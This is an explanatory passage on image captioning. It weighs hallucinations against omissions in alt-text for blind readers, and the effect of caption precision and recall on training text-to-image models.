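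*ROME* (2023) examined an older, very cautious system: Facebook's automatic photo descriptions, which begin with "maybe an image of". Of 100 images, 57 had a faulty description. The faults included 37 omissions and 11 wrong quantities, but only 2 wrongly identified objects. The system would have looked very good if judged by its hallucination rate alone, despite its omissions.

Blind readers don't necessarily want every detail. Fu and colleagues note that alt-text should be short and depend on the text around the image. In one of their examples, the alt-text uses the name "Elsa", which comes from the accompanying post and wouldn't appear in a general caption. A coverage score that counts every visible object could penalise a good alt-text for leaving out the background. The CapArena judgments don't show what blind readers prefer, because none of the annotators had a visual impairment.

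Developers also use captions to train models that generate images from text, and there errors seem to do more harm than omissions. In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) varied the precision and recall of training captions and measured how well the resulting images matched their prompts. Both properties helped, but precision had the larger effect. The pattern was similar for human-written captions and captions from vision-language models.

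Detailed captions are still useful for training image generators. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) replaced the alt-texts in a training set with generated captions, and the model trained on them produced better images. The paper attributes part of the improvement to the captions' closer resemblance to users' prompts, and part to the additional information they gave about each image, which made training more efficient. A captioner tuned to avoid errors by leaving out details would lose some of that efficiency.
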